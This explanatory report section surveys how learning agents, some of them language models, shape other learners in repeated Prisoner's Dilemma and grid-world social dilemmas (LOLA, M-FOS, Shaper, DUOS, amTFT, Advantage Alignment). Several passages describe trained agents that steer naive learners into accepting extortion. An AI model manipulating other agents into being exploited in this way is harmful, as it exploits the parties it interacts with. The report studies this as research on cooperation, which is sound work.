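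Other opponents would expose recitation more clearly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used 13 fixed strategies, including a reverse Tit-for-Tat that opens with defection and then does the opposite of the follower's last move. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a follower that always cooperates with it gets 0 in every round, while one that always defects gets 5 in every round after the first. Models from different providers and generations behaved alike in its competitive games but differed in how much they cooperated. A leader therefore can't assume that different models will respond the same way.

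Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, ran the broadest comparison, testing language models against 240 classical strategies with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The games either lasted 50 rounds, a length the players knew, or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They report that the models usually reached mutual cooperation with highly cooperative strategies and moved towards defection against strategies that defected often. This is the right adjustment in most cases, although defection would have scored higher against unconditional cooperators.

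These conditions are poorly suited to detecting whether a model is reciting familiar advice, though. The prompt named the game and its two moves, whereas Duffy and colleagues called the moves X and Y. With a 5% chance of ending after each round, δ is 0.95, and the best reply to Tit-for-Tat is to cooperate, as the familiar advice recommends. In the 50-round game, the best reply is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 152 points instead of the 150 from steady cooperation. A δ of 0.6 would be more revealing, because the best reply to Tit-for-Tat is then to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which the familiar advice does not recommend.

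Some of the reported numbers also conflict. Singh and colleagues compared the top model, which they don't name in the main text, with ten people. In their table, the model adapts to a change in the opponent's strategy in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4, but their introduction describes the models as slower. The table also gives the model an average payoff of 4.25 against fixed opponents and a cooperation rate of 81.4%. A player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.37 with these payoffs, because cooperating never yields more than 3. The study is reasonable evidence that language models react to what their opponents do, but it doesn't reliably show how well or how fast they react.

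(Researchers can also train a language model for the leader's part: *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, from 2025, includes an agent that learned Tit-for-Tat behaviour.)

### Compared with a best-responding follower

The best-responding follower of the theory changes its behaviour completely when the leader's rule crosses a threshold. People change theirs gradually, and this alters what the leader earns. The cooperation rates in Pool and Grofman's experiment imply roughly these earnings for the computer, in pfennigs a round:

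| Computer copies the follower's last move | From a best-responding follower | From the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 5/8 of the time | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| 7/8 of the time | 5.4 | 2.4 |

A leader still earns more by copying the other player's moves more reliably, but the gain is 1.3 pfennigs, compared with the 6.5 that theory predicts. The subjects also cooperated more than theory predicts with a leader that did not copy reliably enough, so a leader that forgives slightly too often risks less with people than with a perfect payoff maximiser.

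People's errors also affect the choice between Tit-for-Tat and harsher rules. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation with a less patient follower, but many of the people who knew they faced it defected partway through a game. Many later tried to cooperate again, and Tit-for-Tat would have responded by cooperating too.

How closely people follow the theory depends partly on what they think they are playing against. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, matched people with learning algorithms that either imitated human players or maximised profit. The theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's behaviour better when they faced the profit-maximising algorithms. The students who came to accept extortion also knew they faced a machine. People may therefore respond more as the theory predicts to a leader they recognise as a program, which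 would help an extortionate leader more than a Tit-for-Tat leader.

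## Leaders trained to steer other learners

In every case so far, somebody wrote the leader's rule by hand. A leader can also learn its rule from experience, as followers do. If it learns naively, treating the follower's current policy as fixed, both usually end up defecting. To learn something like Tit-for-Tat, the leader has to account for how its own behaviour will affect what the follower learns. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*.

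### Looking one update ahead

Let θ and φ be the leader's and follower's policies, and let L(θ, φ) and F(θ, φ) be their average payoffs. A naive leader treats φ as fixed and moves θ in the direction ∂L/∂θ, which raises L. But the follower also learns, moving φ after each game a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff, to φ + η ∂F/∂φ, where η is the step size. That direction depends on θ, so θ affects L both directly and through what the follower learns.

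Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built a learning rule, LOLA, around the second effect. A LOLA agent tries to raise its payoff as it will be after the follower's next update, which for small steps is approximately

L(θ, φ) + η (∂F/∂φ)(∂L/∂φ).

Differentiating with respect to θ gives the direction in which the agent moves:

∂L/∂θ + η (∂L/∂φ)(∂²F/∂θ∂φ).

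The first term is the naive one. The extra term is a product of two things: how much the leader would gain if the follower's policy changed, and how much the leader's policy alters the direction in which the follower learns. (The full derivative has a third term, which Foerster and colleagues drop in order to concentrate on shaping.)

The copying game, in which the leader responds within the same round, is small enough to work through. The leader returns cooperation with probability p and answers defection with cooperation with probability q, and the follower cooperates with probability x. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0,

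L = (5 − 2p)x + (1 − q)(1 − x) and F = 3px + (1 + 4q)(1 − x).

The leader gains 4 − 2p + q for each unit by which x rises. The follower's incentive to raise x is 3p − 1 − 4q, which grows by 3 for each unit of p and shrinks by 4 for each unit of q. If all three probabilities start at ½ and η is 0.2, the leader's first update looks like this:

| | Direct effect | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
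| Returning cooperation (p) | −1 | +2.1 | +1.1 |
| Forgiving defection (q) | −0.5 | −2.8 | −3.3 |

A naive leader lowers both p and q, drifting towards always defecting. The LOLA leader raises p and lowers q, moving towards Tit-for-Tat.

A Stackelberg leader looks further. It assumes that the follower will go on adapting until it reaches its best reply φ*(θ), so its direction is ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ). Where the best reply changes smoothly,

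dφ*/dθ = −(∂²F/∂θ∂φ)/(∂²F/∂φ²).

Both formulas contain the same cross-derivative. LOLA multiplies it by a fixed step, while the Stackelberg leader multiplies it by the distance the follower would travel before stopping. In the copying game the best reply isn't smooth, because the follower switches from defection to cooperation all at once. A Stackelberg leader therefore can't rely on slopes and has to search for the point where the switch happens, which as before lies at q = 0 and p just above a third. Both kinds of look-ahead favour reciprocity at the start, but only the Stackelberg leader's longer one is sure to find the least reciprocity that makes the follower cooperate.

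### Two LOLA agents

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents with memory-one strategies and a discount factor of 0.96, running each method 50 times. Adding 3 to each of their payoffs gives 3, 2, 1 and 0, which are evenly spaced and so don't convert exactly to 5, 3, 1 and 0. On the 3, 2, 1, 0 scale, each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection. The Stackelberg value is 2.5, which a leader approaches by answering cooperation with cooperation just over half the time.

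| Pair | Match with Tit-for-Tat | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learners, exact gradients | 20.8% | 1.02 |
| LOLA agents, exact gradients | 81.0% | 1.94 |
| Naive learners, gradients estimated from play | 20.0% | 1.02 |
| LOLA agents, gradients estimated from play | 66.4% | 1.83 |

Foerster and colleagues describe the percentages as the probability that agents play Tit-for-Tat. They probably measure how many of the five situations covered by a memory-one strategy the agents handle as Tit-for-Tat would. Two permanent defectors both act like Tit-for-Tat players in only one of the five, after mutual defection, which fits the naive pairs' figure of about a fifth. If so, the LOLA agents matched Tit-for-Tat in about four situations out of five. The percentages can't be the share of pairs that played Tit-for-Tat, because if a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated that way and the rest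 had defected, their average payoff would have been about 1.2. Whatever the percentages measure, the LOLA agents' payoffs show that they cooperated.

An agent choosing between LOLA and naive learning also earns more with LOLA. It earns 1.72 rather than 1.01 against a naive learner, and 1.96 rather than 1.46 against a LOLA agent. Foerster and colleagues then tried a second-order version, which allows for the other agent using LOLA, but it earned 1.83 against LOLA, less than LOLA itself did. They warned that an adversary using a wider kind of search might still outguess a LOLA agent.

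A LOLA agent must know the other player's policy, or estimate it from play, and must assume that the other player follows a particular learning rule. When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly assumes the other is a naive learner. A leader using LOLA also anticipates only one of its follower's updates, though the follower may make hundreds.

### Shaping a whole learning lifetime

Two methods from 2022 trained leaders over a longer horizon. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) trains a leader that keeps one policy while the follower learns. In an inner loop, a new follower with a random policy takes 50 learning steps against the leader, and the program adds up what the leader earns over those steps. An outer loop then adjusts the leader's policy to raise that total. The process repeats with a new follower each time, 10,000 times in all. One version makes the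 adjustment by differentiating through the follower's learning, while the other avoids this by trying 256 slightly different leaders at a time and shifting towards those that earned more.

This is close to commitment as the theory describes it, except that the follower learns gradually and the leader's total payoff includes the rounds before the follower has finished learning. Balaguer and colleagues tested the method in 12 two-player games. In 11, it did as well as the best alternative they tried. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it did clearly better than all the alternatives, which included Tit-for-Tat and LOLA.

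Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, let the leader change its policy as the follower learns. Their method, M-FOS, treats the follower's learning as a larger game. Each step is a whole repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the leader's move is to choose its policy for the next one. A neural network makes this choice based on both players' current policies, and it is trained to increase the leader's total payoff over 100 follower updates. The network doesn't need a description of how the follower learns, because its input includes the follower's updated policy at each step.

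In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), Khan, Willi and colleagues simplified M-FOS into Shaper, a single network with a memory. They distinguish two things a shaper may need to remember: what has happened in the current game (*history*), which Tit-for-Tat uses, and how the follower has changed from one game to the next (*context*).

The table below shows what these leaders earned against naive learners, on a payoff scale of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The set-ups differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

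| Leader | Leader gets | Naive follower gets | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 1.0 | 1.0 | Khan and colleagues |
| LOLA | 1.72 | 1.46 | Foerster and colleagues |
| Good Shepherd | 2.0 | 1.7 | Khan and colleagues |
| M-FOS | 2.49 | 0.86 | Lu and colleagues |
| Shaper | 2.9 | 0.2 | Khan and colleagues |

The Good Shepherd leaves its follower nearly as well off as mutual cooperation would, but followers of M-FOS and Shaper get less than the 1 they could have had by always defecting. Shaper itself earns more than the Stackelberg value of 2.5. No fixed rule could do this to a best-responding follower. M-FOS and Shaper can do it because a naive learner moves in small steps towards the best reply to a policy that the leader has already dropped. Lu and colleagues show that M-FOS plays Tit-for-Tat until the follower has become cooperative enough, then alternates between an extortionate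 policy and plain defection.

To check this explanation, the researchers paired M-FOS with a follower that sees the leader's next policy and works out its best reply before playing. The leader's payoff fell to 2.29, below the Stackelberg value, and the two players' payoffs lay close to a straight line that favoured the leader. M-FOS had learned Press and Dyson's extortion without being given the strategy.

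Khan and colleagues ran a different check, in which the follower stopped learning after two games. Shaper detected this, and if the follower had stopped at full cooperation, Shaper defected against it from then on, because its reciprocity had been a way to train the follower, which could no longer learn.

M-FOS also found the weakness in LOLA that Foerster and colleagues had suspected, earning 2.27 to LOLA's 0.91. But this result depended on the optimisation method. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two methods and put the better result in their main table. With the other method, M-FOS earned 1.97 and LOLA 1.98, which is nearly full cooperation.

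Two M-FOS agents can also cooperate. Lu and colleagues trained them on a schedule that begins with naive learners as partners and gradually replaces them with other M-FOS agents. The pairs averaged 1.99 and mostly settled on Tit-for-Tat. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) likewise reports that M-FOS commonly exploits naive learners when it trains against them, and reciprocates when it trains against itself.

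Balaguer and colleagues also trained a leader to maximize its followers' total welfare instead of its own reward. Four players decided how much of their money to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and the leader decided how to divide it. The division it learned produced more welfare than an equal split or a division in proportion to contributions. It also did better with human players in an experiment with 236 groups, although the researchers discarded 39% of the responses because participants dropped out.

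### Cooperation through adaptation within one game

The methods described so far separate a slow leader from a fast follower. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) does not. Its agents are all alike, and each uses ordinary reinforcement learning to increase its own payoff, but they train with an unusual set of co-players.

Each agent is a small recurrent network that reads the whole history of a 100-round game. It plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one strategy whose five probabilities of cooperating are drawn at random. It must work out from play which kind of opponent it has. Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was A2C, a standard algorithm. In the other, the network learns to predict the course of the game, simulates 15 rounds ahead and favours the moves that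 turn out well. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

They explain this with a mechanism that Meulemans and colleagues had proposed in 2025, and tested it one step at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify each opponent during the game and to move to the best reply. Its weights no longer changed, but it behaved like a learner within the game.
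2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, because an opponent that adapts to whatever it meets will adapt to an extortioner by cooperating.
3. They took two extortioners from the second step and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within the game, further training reinforced the change, and they ended up cooperating.

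The third step is compatible with the earlier result that two extortionate strategies leave both players with a payoff of 1, because the players in that result followed fixed rules and neither could give way. Weis and colleagues' agents adapt while they extort, so each can steer the other and also be steered.

Two ablations, each removing one part of the set-up, support the explanation. The agents ended in mutual defection when they trained only with other learning agents, and also when they were told at the start of the game what kind of opponent they had. An agent with that information can have one policy for fixed strategies and another for fellow learners. The second policy doesn't have to adapt during the game, so the other agent has no adaptation to shape.

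The third step is less reliable than the first two. With A2C, the two extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they fell back to mutual defection. In the mixed population, both training methods led to cooperation across ten runs. But these agents mostly defected once they recognised a fixed opponent that wouldn't retaliate as Tit-for-Tat does.

### An update rule discovered from experience

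Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a learning rule rather than a policy or player. Their system, DUOS, starts each "lifetime" with a random memory-one policy and changes it after every 20-round match. A small network computes the changes. For each of the five situations, its inputs are how often the situation came up, how often the opponent cooperated in it, DUOS's own probability of cooperating and the average payoff. The network then raises or lowers the log-odds of cooperating in that situation by at most 1, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73% or from 90% to 96%.

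The network never receives the opponent's policy, payoffs or learning method as input. During training, Lee and colleagues add random noise to the policy changes the network outputs and play four lifetimes from the same starting policies. They reinforce a change if it led to higher payoffs from that point on than in the other three lifetimes. The aim is a high average payoff over lifetimes of up to 100 matches. They freeze the network after training, so DUOS is committed to a rule for changing its policy but not to any one policy.

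In the first stage of training, its partners were copies of itself (40%), naive learners (40%), players that nearly always cooperated (10%) and players that nearly always defected (10%). In the second stage, Lee and colleagues trained opponents to exploit it and added them to the mixture.

They then ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with nine learning methods over 50 matches, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The last column of the table below gives each method's score against a copy of itself, scaled so the worst entrant gets 0 and the best gets 1.

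| Method | Earns from a naive learner | Leaves the naive learner | Tournament average | Against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 | 2.18 | 1.000 |
| LOLA (estimating the other's policy) | 2.90 | 2.60 | 1.96 | 0.428 |
| Shaper | 3.53 | 1.57 | 1.94 | 0.327 |
| M-FOS (trained on naive learners) | 3.88 | 1.08 | 1.91 | 0.005 |
| Naive learner | – | – | 1.64 | 0.031 |

DUOS came first. Part of its lead came from its pairing with the naive learner, but it would still have come first without that pairing, averaging 1.93 to LOLA's 1.83. Like Tit-for-Tat in Axelrod's tournaments, it won on total points even though its opponents outscored it in most of its pairings, six out of eight. LOLA exploited the naive learner far less than the other shapers in the table, whose longer horizons made them greedier.

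By the last match, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. A best-responding follower would cooperate only if its cooperation were returned at least a third of the time. To find out why the naive learner kept cooperating, Lee and colleagues replayed the lifetimes with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start. The naive learner then cooperated in 14.1% of rounds in the last match, and DUOS's payoff in that match fell from 4.39 to 1.37. The learner's cooperation therefore came from the way DUOS's policy changed over time, and the final policy would have been a poor commitment.

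By contrast, DUOS and a copy of itself cooperate in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime and 99.8% by the end, with an average payoff of 2.93. DUOS receives no signal that its opponent is a copy, and copies from different training runs cooperate in much the same way.

DUOS had the best average score of the four methods that played all five games. It ranked second in Matching Pennies (a game of pure conflict), third in Chicken, fifth in Stag Hunt (which rewards coordination), and third in a game played on a grid. In Chicken and Stag Hunt, it used the update rule it had learned in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It scored about 0.1 points a round in Chicken against both M-FOS and Shaper because neither player gave way, a problem that hand-written leaders can also have when they play another leader.

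The tournament shows that DUOS beats other learning methods. It had no fixed Tit-for-Tat player, so it doesn't show whether DUOS also beats a simple commitment among the same players.

### Language models as shapers

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the approach to Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model from 2024. Two copies that learned naively ended in mutual defection, with a payoff of 1 each. The researchers then turned one copy into a shaper. Both copies saw the last round's result in their prompts, but the shaper also saw a running count of each of the four outcomes. The follower updated its weights after every 20-round game, while the shaper updated only after five games, so its rewards reflected what the follower had learned in between.

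The shaper led its follower into exploitable behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Matching Pennies. It also improved the result for both players in Stag Hunt and in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma altered to make it cooperative. The method was the same in every game, so the payoffs determined whether it produced exploitation or cooperation. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a shaper gains most by teaching a naive learner to accept being exploited.

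*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy in social dilemmas. Models trained with Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that uses estimates of the other player's values, cooperated with cooperators and punished defectors. They also held up against new agents trained to exploit them. By contrast, GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model without this training, did not guide its opponents towards outcomes good for both.

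The method's reliability in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma is less clear. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce Advantage Alignment's original result there with small networks and failed in all six runs. The original code for that experiment was not available, so their reconstruction may be at fault.

### Method, symmetry or training partners

Every successful opponent shaper makes the *follower* cooperate, but the leader may or may not cooperate too. The same algorithm extorts in one setting and cooperates in another, so the method alone can't be responsible for mutual cooperation, though many papers present opponent shaping as a route to cooperation.

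Symmetry isn't enough for cooperation either. Two naive learners are symmetric, and they defect. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, two copies of M-FOS that had trained only on naive learners also defected, and they did slightly worse than a pair of naive learners. When M-FOS trained this way played Shaper trained the same way, they earned only 1.42 and 1.35, respectively. Both had learned to exploit a follower that gives way, but not to give way themselves.

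The result depends on the training partners. When Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS on Lu and colleagues' schedule, with naive learners first and other M-FOS agents later, pairs averaged 2.99 out of a possible 3, even though each agent trained only for its own payoff. Cooperation lasted through the final third of the schedule, which included no naive learners.

The early partners seem to matter because they give an agent a reason to shape other agents. An agent surrounded by defectors that never respond has nothing to gain by cooperating. With a partner that adapts, it finds that conditional cooperation earns it more, and only then can it discover that other agents are doing the same to it. Weis and colleagues' random strategies provide this reason indirectly, by making the agents adaptable. In LOLA, the reason comes from the formula, in which each agent assumes that the other is a naive learner,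 even when neither is.

Weis and colleagues' agents, trained only with one another, defected, but a version of DUOS that Lee and colleagues trained purely against itself, with no naive learners or fixed strategies, reached full cooperation within about ten matches. The most likely explanation is that when DUOS plays a copy of itself in training, each copy is credited with the average of the two payoffs, so exploiting the other copy earns it nothing. Lee and colleagues point out that in a symmetric game this is a correct way to improve a rule that both players share. They are right, but the rule that would be best if everyone adopted it may not be the best for a selfish leader facing an independent opponent. The standard version of DUOS used the same scoring for its games against itself, so its cooperation in those games is weak evidence that selfish shapers will cooperate.

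Shapers trained only on naive learners can sometimes still cooperate with each other. In a grid-world version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Khan and colleagues found that two Shapers trained this way earned about 16.5 each, against 5.6 for naive pairs. Two Good Shepherd leaders in the same test earned nothing. They had no memory, so they couldn't adjust to each other, whereas Shaper can change its behaviour as it goes. This again suggests that a shaper must itself be open to shaping.

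The best direct evidence for the role of training partners comes from two ablations by Weis and colleagues, which used small networks in a single game. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2025 method of Meulemans and colleagues, the source of the three-step explanation. Their version learned to shape naive learners, as the original had. But it scored 0.035 on a test with a pass mark of 0.5 when they trained it in a mixed population, where cooperation should have appeared.

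## Reciprocity where cooperation is not a single labelled move

Tit-for-Tat can copy its opponent because the Prisoner's Dilemma has only two moves and everyone knows which one is defection. In most situations that resemble the dilemma, no single move is labelled this way. Researchers often study such situations with Coins, a computer game in which a red player and a blue player move around a 5 × 5 grid where red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up a coin of either colour, but loses 2 points whenever the other player picks up a coin of the first player's colour. The two do best if they leave each other's coins alone, but each is tempted to take the other's coins for the extra points.

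The only moves in Coins are up, down, left and right. A step to the left might lead towards the other player's coin or just across the board, so copying it is pointless. Harm can also show up long after the act that caused it. In Harvest, another of these games, apples grow back only near other apples, so a player who strips a patch bare hurts everyone later. Retaliation is slow too, because a player must walk to the other's coins before taking them. A leader therefore needs a way to measure how far its follower has departed from cooperation and how much retaliation is enough.

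### Pricing a defection

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) proposed a solution in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Their leader, called amTFT (approximate Markov Tit-for-Tat), works as follows:

1. Before the game, it learns two policies by playing against a copy of itself. It learns a cooperative policy when each copy's reward is the sum of both players' points, and a selfish policy when each copy's reward is its own points.
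2. During the game, it plays the cooperative policy and compares each of the follower's moves with the one that policy would have chosen. If they differ, it simulates the next part of the game many times from each of the two moves, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the follower's average points is the *debit*, an estimate of what the follower gained by deviating.
3. It adds up the debits and keeps cooperating while the total is below a threshold.
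4. Once the total passes the threshold, it runs more simulations to find how many turns of selfish play would cost the follower more than it gained. It plays selfishly for that long, clears the debt and returns to cooperating.

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a defection has a debit of 5 − 3 = 2. One round of mutual defection would only cancel this debit, so amTFT has to punish for at least two rounds. Like a leader using the fixed-length punishments discussed earlier, amTFT returns to cooperation after a set number of rounds whatever the follower does, but it calculates that number during play.

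Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that if the policies and estimates are exact and a long enough punishment outweighs any gain from deviating, even a follower that knows everything about the leader does best by cooperating whenever the leader does. They tested approximate versions in Coins and compared them with a grim trigger leader, which switched permanently to selfish play as soon as the follower's move differed from the cooperative policy's.

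| Leader | Points with a copy of itself | Points lost to a selfish partner, compared with being selfish too | What the partner gains by cooperating instead of being selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | 16 | 33 |

Only amTFT made cooperation more rewarding than defection. Grim trigger treated any unexpected step as a defection, and because two cooperative players can take different routes to the same coin, it did no better than selfish play. amTFT ignored harmless detours because their debit is about zero. The results were similar in a version of Pong in which scoring a point made the other player lose 2, so that both did best by gently hitting the ball back and forth.

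These partners had fixed policies. To test whether a partner could learn to cooperate with amTFT, Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed the leader's rule and trained a new selfish learner against it in Coins. Learners facing an always-cooperative leader learned to exploit it, and those facing a selfish leader learned to grab every coin, though more slowly. Learners facing amTFT learned to cooperate, and the amTFT leader earned more than a selfish leader did. The committed leader's argument therefore held in a game with no labelled moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich couldn't repeat the test in Pong because the learner would have had to value the distant future more than their training method could reliably handle.

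The simulations take a lot of computation. A network could replace them by learning to predict the value of each move, but cooperative players never take each other's coins, so their games contain no examples of the moves the network most needs to evaluate. Lerer and Peysakhovich got a network to work in Coins only by adding training games in which one player sometimes moved selfishly or at random.

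### Matching a partner's niceness

In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) built reciprocating agents, called imitators, that learn during play alongside a selfish learner, without simulations or ready-made policies. An imitator's reward is its usual points from the game minus a penalty when its recent "niceness" differs from the selfish learner's. The niceness of an action is how much it raises or lowers the other player's expected future points, and older actions count for less. The researchers wrote a measure of niceness by hand for each game in one version and trained a network to estimate it in another. After training in Coins, the network's estimates averaged −0.35 for taking the imitator's coin and about zero for everything else.

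Eccles and colleagues call the selfish learner the leader because the others copy it. In this report's terms, the imitators are the leaders, because they are bound to reciprocate and the selfish learner adapts to them. The imitators are committed to reciprocity as a goal, though, and their policies keep changing as they learn to achieve it.

The researchers also tested groups of five, with one selfish learner and four imitators. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river, which gives the cleaner no reward. The selfish learner learned to lead regular cleaning trips, which the imitators joined, and the group collected far more apples than five selfish learners did. In Harvest, the group with imitators at first picked apples too quickly, as selfish groups did, but then recovered.

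Two further tests in Cleanup show that the incentive to cooperate came from reciprocity. Imitators that copied the selfish learner's general behaviour, without matching its niceness, did no better than selfish agents. When several copies of a trained selfish learner continued learning together without imitators, their contributions quickly fell because cooperating no longer increased their own rewards.

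In Coins, the imitators didn't reach the near-perfect cooperation that amTFT achieved. Eccles and colleagues suggest that amTFT is easier to learn from because it switches between two very different policies, while an imitator adjusts its behaviour gradually. Godfather's unwavering behaviour gave it a similar advantage in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But amTFT would struggle in Cleanup, where the best joint plan has some players cleaning while others eat. Those roles can be assigned in many ways, so the leader has no single cooperative policy to compare the others' moves against.

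### Whose idea of cooperation

The same difficulty can arise with only two players. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that all cooperative policies are compatible and divide the points in the same way. Clifton and Riché (2020) make the choice of a cooperative outcome explicit in *Towards cooperation in learning games*. Their method, learning Tit-for-Tat, starts from a *welfare function*, a formula that scores how good an outcome is for the players together, most simply by adding up their payoffs.

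Clifton and Riché's leader and its partner both learn during play, so the leader has no finished cooperative policy to compare the partner's moves with. Instead, it tests whether the partner's recent moves look like those of an agent *learning* to maximise the welfare function. It fits two models to those moves. The first assumes that the partner is learning in this way, with an unknown amount of exploration, and the second can fit any behaviour. If the second model fits reliably better, the leader punishes the partner for one episode of 20 rounds, using a policy trained to minimise the partner's payoff. It also announces the punishment, so that a partner of the same kind will not mistake it for a defection and retaliate.

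The leader must decide how much evidence to require before punishing. Clifton and Riché tried different standards in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs equivalent to 3, 2, 1 and 0. They also built an exploiter that ran the leader's test on its own behaviour and defected whenever it expected to go unpunished. The exploiter below assumes that the leader uses the lenient test. The averages cover 4,000 rounds and have standard errors of up to 0.1.

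| Leader's test | Leader and a partner with the same test | Leader and exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.72, 1.80 | 2.09, 1.19 |
| Lenient | 1.89, 1.89 | 1.59, 2.02 |

A strict leader sometimes punishes an innocent partner, while a lenient one loses points to an exploiter that knows how lenient it is. Choosing how strict to be resembles choosing how often to forgive in a noisy game. In longer games, the leader reached mutual cooperation with every exploiter tested, but it kept punishing a naive selfish learner, which greatly lowered its own score.

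Clifton and Riché leave open which welfare function to use. The choice hardly matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the players' positions are identical and any function that treats them alike selects mutual cooperation. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study games without this symmetry in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In one, the players get 4 and 1 if they agree on one plan, 2 each if they agree on another, and nothing if they choose differently. Reasonable principles favour different outcomes in this game. The first plan gives the highest total, the second is the most equal, and tossing a coin between them gives averages of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product, another common measure of fairness.

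Two reciprocators with different principles can punish each other. Suppose A and B can work on a joint project each round, which gives A 4 points and B 1. B can instead keep the proceeds of A's work, which gives B 3 points and A none. If either refuses to work, both get nothing. A wants the highest total, which requires B to work on the joint project every round. B wants equal shares, so it keeps the proceeds every second round, which would give each an average of 2. Each refuses to work in the round after the other breaches its standard.

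| Round | A | B | A gets | B gets | Who sees a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works | Works | 4 | 1 | Nobody |
| 2 | Works | Keeps the proceeds | 0 | 3 | A |
| 3 | Refuses | Works | 0 | 0 | B |
| 4 | Works | Refuses | 0 | 0 | A |
| 5 | Refuses | Works | 0 | 0 | B |

Rounds 4 and 5 then repeat forever. Neither player is trying to cheat, and each would do better under the other's standard. A would get 2 points a round under B's standard, and B would get 1 under A's.

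Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, the pairs generally cooperated. In the asymmetric games, cooperation fell slightly when both agents had trained with the same welfare function and sharply when they had trained with different ones. In an asymmetric version of Coins, amTFT agents punished some moves the partner made in pursuit of a different fair outcome. In the game with payoffs of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, amTFT agents didn't punish, since a partner gains nothing by choosing a different plan, and mismatched pairs kept choosing differently and getting nothing.

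One remedy is to give the leader a list of acceptable welfare functions. When the partner's behaviour doesn't fit the function the leader is currently using, the leader first checks whether it fits another on the list. If it does, the leader picks again from the list instead of punishing. In the experiments, coordination failed only when the two players' lists had nothing in common.

But a flexible player is open to exploitation by a stubborn one. Suppose that two flexible players are equally likely to settle on either plan in the same game. Their average payoffs are then:

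| | B accepts either standard | B insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts either standard** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **A insists on the highest total** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player gains by insisting if the other is flexible, and both get nothing if both insist. This is the same contest as the one between two would-be leaders, except that each player can sincerely claim to want only what is fair. Flexibility therefore prevents accidental conflict but doesn't settle who should give way.

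### Reciprocity built into the learning rule

LOLA and M-FOS made their agents reciprocate by looking ahead at how the other player would learn. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found a simpler way in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. An action's *advantage* to a player is how much better it is than what that player could expect on average at that point. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage to the agent is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces that number with

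own advantage now + weight × (sum of own past advantages) × (other player's advantage now),

where older advantages count for less. The added term is positive when its two factors have the same sign:

| How the interaction has gone for the agent so far | The present action helps the other player | The present action hurts the other player |
|---|---|---|
| Well | More likely | Less likely |
| Badly | Less likely | More likely |

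This rule reciprocates as Tit-for-Tat does, but it doesn't need moves labelled "cooperate" and "defect". Suppose taking the other player's coin has an advantage of 1 for the agent and −2 for the other player, and the weight is 0.5. If the agent's past advantages add up to 3, the total is 1 + 0.5 × 3 × (−2) = −2, and the agent learns to leave the coin. If they add up to −3, the total is 1 + 0.5 × (−3) × (−2) = 4, and it learns to take the coin. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update contains a term of the same kind.

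In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their agents learned something close to Tit-for-Tat, although Lee and colleagues later failed to reproduce this with small networks. In a negotiation game, agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards cooperated with each other, but also with selfish agents that exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and were not open to such exploitation. The largest test was a seven-player version of Harvest, in which five copies of an agent shared the apples with two exploiters. On a scale where an agent moving at random scores 0 and a well-trained exploiter scores 1, the best of ten Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63. The best of the other methods scored 0.94.

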